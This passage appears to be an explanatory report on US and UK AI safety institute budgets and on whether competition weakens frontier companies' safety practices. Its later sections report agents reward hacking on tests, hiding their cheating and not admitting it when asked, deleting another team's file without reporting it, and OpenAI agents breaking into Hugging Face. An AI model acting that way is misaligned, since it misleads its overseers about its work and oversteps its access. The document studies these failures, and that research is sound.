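Even the full $20 million would be only a third more than the $15 million CAISSI has now, rather than double, because the loan already fills part of the gap. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with that money the centre could do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better".

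The figure is $20 million because a House rule stops a bill from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Obernolte's withdrawn amendment for $100 million would have far exceeded that ceiling. His draft with Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would also authorise $100 million, but most Democrats disliked how many state AI laws it would override. As of July the two hadn't introduced it and were trying to pass parts of it separately.

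The appropriations were also late. The American fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October 2026, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) was still a committee draft on 12 November. When Congress misses the deadline, agencies usually continue on the previous year's funding for a while, which makes it difficult for a small centre to hire.

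### What a small budget can buy

If a technical expert costs $300,000 a year, including pay, taxes and office space, CAISSI's $15 million would pay for 50 of them, with nothing left for computers or other staff. At that rate, the 80 to 150 technical staff in the Federation of American Scientists' plan would cost $24 million to $45 million, so the House bill wouldn't cover even the smallest version.

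A small group can still be very good. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, is CAISSI's head of AI safety, and one excellent researcher may find a flaw that 20 average ones miss. But one person can't study viruses, hacking and hidden goals all in the week before a release. A centre this small also suffers badly when two or three people leave, and ABC News reports that CAISSI has had departures.

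Running tests is fairly cheap. A full attempt at AISI's cyber range with Claude Opus 4.6 cost $85, so $1 million would buy nearly 12,000 attempts. Owning the computers costs much more. If an advanced chip and the equipment around it cost $40,000, the 512 chips in the federation's larger design would cost about $20 million, more than CAISSI gets in a year. AISI has an advantage because it can use public supercomputers whose cost isn't in its budget.

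Tests are also getting longer. A model answers an exam question in seconds, while an agent attempting a 20-hour hacking task may write millions of words. Testers will need longer tasks to find the limits of each new generation of models. Cheaper models will offset some of the added cost, but a fixed budget could still cover fewer attempts at the most important tasks over time. Neither AISI nor CAISI could afford to train its own frontier model to study how dangerous behaviour develops, even with the extra £120 million.

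Even if Congress raised CAISSI's budget to $100 million, a developer could still refuse to give it access to a new model. Anthropic reportedly withheld a model from AISI, which is much better funded than CAISSI.

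## Whether competition reduces companies' own safety work

Companies do most of the research on making their models safe and decide who else may test them, so public institutes can't replace that work if competition weakens it. If the race argument is right, a developer will test for less time, weaken its promises and disclose less as rivals catch up. People who put capability first expect customers to pay for AI they can trust, safety to get cheaper as methods improve, and companies to copy each other's good practices.

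Both sides could be right about different precautions, since customers notice some of them and not others.

### Clauses about rivals in the safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. METR proposed such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one, so this voluntary precaution has spread through a very competitive industry. But the frameworks of all three leading American developers also include provisions about their competitors.

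| Framework | Precaution | How it depends on competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Safeguards for dangerous models | Anthropic might lower them if a rival reached the same abilities without equivalent safeguards |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Overall safety effort | Anthropic promises to match or exceed its rivals' efforts |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Delaying development | Applies if Anthropic thinks it is leading the race and the risk of catastrophe is significant |
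| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Safeguards for high-risk models | OpenAI may adjust them if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind 2.0, February 2025 | The framework's protocols in general | Google's use of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
| Google DeepMind 3.1, April 2026 | Security against theft | Google expects the full benefit only if the whole industry adopts similar measures |

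Anthropic made the biggest change when version 3.0 of its safety policy dropped a commitment to pause training. The original policy, as PC Gamer quotes it, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind. According to Firstpost, Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation for the change. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that there was little sense in making "unilateral commitments if competitors are blazing ahead".

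This is the most direct evidence for the race argument, because a company weakened a precaution and named competition as a reason. It isn't conclusive, since blaming rivals makes a company look better than admitting that a promise had become inconvenient. Anthropic (2026) also said that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, a problem that a company with no competitors would have had too.

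The new policy gave up Anthropic's clearest promise to stop, but it also added some precautions and more disclosure. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old version set out the safeguards each level of ability would require. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead begins with recommendations for the whole industry, then sets out a roadmap of the company's own safety goals and requires regular risk reports, with provisions for outside review. By April, Anthropic had met two of the roadmap's goals, including launching several ambitious research projects.

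People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely think it did. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers were less careful. But many people had understood the pause as a firm commitment, and a promise does little to counter competitive pressure if it lapses when that pressure becomes intense. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

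OpenAI's clause has more conditions. Before lowering its requirements, OpenAI says it would confirm that the risks had changed, tell the public, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

There is some logic to this. Suppose 1,000 criminals want a model's help and a rival's unprotected model already gives it to 900 of them. If OpenAI then removed its safeguards, it would help at most another 100, while keeping them would still annoy its honest customers. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether lowering its safeguards was justified, despite having a stake in the answer, and a more capable model could also give the first 900 much more help. A third company could then cite both poorly protected models when it lowered its own safeguards. The last condition keeps OpenAI's safeguards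 above its rival's level, but if the rival were very careless, OpenAI could still weaken them a lot.

Fortune (2025) reported that the same 2025 update also made it voluntary, rather than mandatory, for OpenAI to test whether a model could spread disinformation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, argues that the document leaves the required level of assurance so vague that it "isn't much of a commitment".

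Google DeepMind, by contrast, announced in September 2025, five months after OpenAI had relaxed its rules on persuasion, that its framework would cover additional risks, including harmful manipulation (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). The next version, in April 2026, raised the security standard for models that criminals could misuse, to better protect those models from dishonest employees and well-funded thieves. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls this an improvement overall but describes the governance section as thin and outside accountability as limited.

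Google's statement about security is also milder than its two rivals' clauses. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, Google acknowledges that its measures provide their full benefit only if other developers adopt them too. This is probably true because a thief who can't steal Google's model may steal a similar one elsewhere. Companies could use this point as an excuse to do less or, equally, as an argument for a common standard.

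Three competing AI companies revised their safety frameworks within about a year, and not all of them weakened theirs. Competition may push companies to take fewer precautions, but they still have some choice.

### Testing time and missing documents

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers had less than a week to safety-test OpenAI's new model o3, whereas testers of GPT-4 had six months. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

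The shorter testing time fits the race argument well, since OpenAI had a long lead when it tested GPT-4 and several close rivals by 2025. But OpenAI had also automated many of its tests by then, and work that might once have taken a team weeks can now run in an afternoon. Automated tests find only what they were designed to find, so they can't fully replace two months of experts trying things out. A short testing period is therefore a useful warning sign, but the number of days is a poor measure of how much a company learned.

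Companies have also released models without publishing safety documents at the same time. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July without one and published it the following month.

When a company publishes a model's safety report late, customers have to choose a model, and other researchers have to decide what to check, before they can read the results. This doesn't mean that the company skipped the tests. A company in a hurry can easily postpone writing the report because the delay doesn't harm anyone who has to approve the launch.

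The law now makes it harder for companies to cut some of their safety work. California requires large developers to publish a safety report when they release a new frontier model. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to explain how it meets that law and the EU's code of practice. A legal duty is easier to keep under competition than a voluntary promise because it also binds a company's rivals.

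### Grades for safety practice

The Future of Life Institute publishes a safety index of the leading AI companies about twice a year. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that seven independent experts graded nine companies in six areas for the summer 2026 edition. Anthropic came first overall and in five of the six areas. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reports that the industry as a whole was failing to deal with "existential" threats.

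The index gives an overall letter grade, as a school would. These were the grades of the three leading American companies in 2025.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C |

None of the three got worse in those five months, although competition was intense. The summer 2026 review was more pessimistic about the trend. Krishan describes companies abandoning earlier limits on military work and reversing their own red lines. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that a third-party review, probably the same one, found that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

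The index has weaknesses as evidence of how competition affects safety work. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, though outside experts do the grading. The graders also depend heavily on what companies publish, so a company with excellent written policies may score higher than one that does excellent safety work but says little about it. The index compares Anthropic with its competitors rather than with its own earlier record, so its first place doesn't conflict with its dropped promise to pause.

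Testing the models directly avoids part of this problem. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, compared how much it would cost an attacker to get past four companies' safeguards under identical conditions. Two companies' safeguards held up well, while the other two could be bypassed at low cost. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard using only defences that at least one developer already had in place, so the two weaker companies could have done better without inventing anything. Running those defences would still cost them money and might irritate some customers.

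### How often companies' agents cheat

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, published a comparison of cheating by AI agents on 1 December 2026. An agent cheats, or "reward hacks", when it satisfies an automatic check without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan used 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

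Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives each model's average across the scenarios. It covers 20 models, including these nine.

| Model | Company | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
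| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In 50 tasks like these, a user could expect Gemini 3.8 Flash to cheat about 31 times and GPT-6.2 Astra perhaps once or not at all. Small differences in the table mean little. Opus 5.5, for example, may not be much better than Gemini 4 Neon, because its confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

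The amount of competition in the industry can't fully explain the differences in the table, so the table doesn't reliably show which companies cut corners to keep up. Google made both the model that cheated most often and one that cheated about an eighth as often, and it faced much the same rivals with each. Anthropic's rate fell by more than two-thirds between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Other factors, such as a model's size or how the company trained it, may contribute to these differences.

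The ranking also fits both sides of the argument over whether competition reduces safety work. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a weaker team that knows its own position takes more risks, which might explain xAI's score. But OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete as hard as any company, have the seven lowest rates between them, which could count against the view that competition reduces safety work. To choose between these explanations, a researcher would need to know how the companies' rates changed when their positions in the race changed.

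Cheating rates also depend on the test. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked OpenAI's Astra to play chess in a test of its ability. Astra secretly used a chess program in all 20 attempts. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as the model's own thinking, Astra used the program in none of five attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate under the new wording could still be as high as 45%, but the difference is large enough to show that wording matters. Hoang thinks the original instruction was ambiguous, since a model trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability.

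Agents are also more likely to cheat when they see other agents cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents from six frontier models. Agents rarely cheated when they worked alone, but 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted also cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A model could therefore seem honest when tested as a single agent but cheat when deployed by a customer, where dozens of agents might work together.

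AISI's results were less favorable to the leading companies. It tested five frontier models on hacking tasks in July. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked. The models and tasks were different from Gray Swan's, so the two results don't conflict.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

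On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. They replied in a public letter on 8 October, and OpenAI defended its decision the next day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

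Korbak, Wang and Balesni had all worked on subjects where a company's commercial interests can conflict with its safety work. They describe their jobs in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak was METR's technical contact when it investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Balesni also worked on that investigation, and on keeping models' written reasoning useful to the people who monitor the models. Wang helped lead the work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and coined the term "pacing" for slowing down frontier development. A petition that adopted the term has 394 signatures from OpenAI employees.

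OpenAI says that an investigation found the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company gave few details but said it couldn't do its work "without a high degree of trust". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI also sent its staff a memo about the matter.

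The researchers deny wrongdoing and deny leaking to the press. Korbak was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he answered that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it with people at other companies. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

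Korbak and colleagues objected more to the effect on the people who remain. They wrote that nobody could tell what was allowed, because conduct that had been normal a month earlier now seemed to be grounds for dismissal. A researcher who is unsure of the rules may decide not to send METR a worrying result, and outsiders would not know it had been withheld.

Outsiders cannot judge which account is right without seeing the policies and the messages. Both could be partly true if the three broke a rule to do safety work that their managers had encouraged. Competition could have contributed even if nobody at OpenAI wanted to punish dissent. A company with close rivals has more secrets worth protecting, and a competitor may want the same details that an evaluator needs, such as how a model was trained to reason. But even a monopoly would need to keep some of this material from criminals and foreign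 spies.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors, including Apollo Research, which Balesni had helped to found. This is some evidence against the idea that OpenAI wanted to exclude outsiders. It may have planned the agreements before October, or hurried to sign them because of the criticism. Written agreements should at least clarify what employees may share.

### Restraint, cooperation and safety that sells

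In September 2026, OpenAI decided to halt the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, which is the best recent example of a company accepting a commercial loss. The decision shows that the simplest version of the race argument, in which no company ever waits, is wrong. A short pause by a leading company is compatible with the more careful version, because in race models a leader can be as cautious as its lead permits.

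The restricted releases of Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6 are weaker evidence because the US government was behind them, so they show little about what the companies would have done by themselves. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" until 9 July because the government had asked it to.

Rival AI companies sometimes cooperate. *AISN #87* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced in early December that each had discovered flaws in cryptography that keeps online communication secure, and that both were working with the government. Both companies depend on that cryptography, and neither could easily have made money by publishing an attack on it, so cooperating was much easier than agreeing to delay a profitable model would be.

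Large companies also maintain safety programmes that slow at least some launches. Google (2026) says a forum at Google DeepMind must approve each model release, and that the company monitors its products for misuse afterwards. Its framework also requires a safety case before Google can widely deploy a model. None of this shows how often the forum refuses a release, which would be better evidence of its power than the fact that it exists.

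Some safety research has made products much better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began partly as research on getting AI to do what people intend. People compare a model's answers, and the model is trained to give more of the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano, now at CAISSI, was one of the method's developers. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times larger without this training. The method helped make ChatGPT a success, and every major developer adopted something like it.

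Reinforcement learning from human feedback served both safety and profit on a huge scale, and it also sped up the race. ChatGPT's success attracted the investment and rivals that now put companies under pressure to spend less time on testing. The method also rewards answers that people like, so it can teach a model to flatter its users.

The same may be true of preventing agents from cheating. A customer who asks an agent to repair a program wants it to work, not merely pass the tests, so OpenAI and Anthropic have a strong commercial reason to reduce cheating. They have much less commercial reason to look for hidden dangers that might never affect a paying customer. If competition does harm safety work, it most likely harms the search for these dangers, and neither Gray Swan's table nor companies' sales figures would show the damage.

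### What would have happened without competition

Nobody can observe how much safety work OpenAI or Anthropic would do without rivals. A monopoly would have more time to test each model, but it might not use that time, since customers unhappy with its safety couldn't switch to a competitor. It might also publish less, because readers couldn't compare its model cards with a competitor's more detailed ones. Without competition there would also be no Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI partly over how it handled safety.

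The change in OpenAI's testing between GPT-4 and o3 comes fairly close to a useful comparison, because the company was the same and its lead had shrunk. But its tests, its models and many of its staff had also changed. Anthropic's two policies give another before-and-after comparison, and Anthropic named competition as a cause. Comparing companies at a single moment, as the safety index and Gray Swan do, removes the effect of time but leaves the differences between the companies.

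A better method would combine the two. If one developer lost its lead while another's position stayed the same, and both published how long they tested their models, researchers could compare how testing time changed at each.

| | Days of testing before | Days of testing after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that lost its lead | 40 | 25 | −15 |
| Developer whose position stayed the same | 38 | 30 | −8 |

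Both developers tested for less time, perhaps because automation made testing quicker. If automation would have saved each developer eight days, the other seven days of the first developer's cut are an estimate of competition's effect. It is hard to find a second developer whose competitive position hasn't changed, because all the frontier companies watch each other, and when one loses its lead, another has usually gained it.

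Government interventions might provide something closer to a natural experiment. When the American government took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable offline, Anthropic's competitors had one less rival. If they then tested their next models for longer, that would support the argument that competition reduces safety work. If they instead released them sooner to win Anthropic's customers, competition would appear to have an even stronger effect. One episode couldn't settle the matter, especially since competitors might have slowed down for fear that the government would take their models offline too.

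Researchers could also compare a company's voluntary safety commitments with its legal duties. If competition is eroding safety work, the company would be expected to weaken its voluntary commitments when rivals catch up but keep taking the steps that California and the EU require. If it weakens both, or neither, something else is probably responsible. For any of these comparisons, researchers would need to know when testers first got each model, how many people and how much computing power the testers had, and whether anyone asked for more time. The auditors that companies have promised to hire by the end of December could record this without revealing how the models work.
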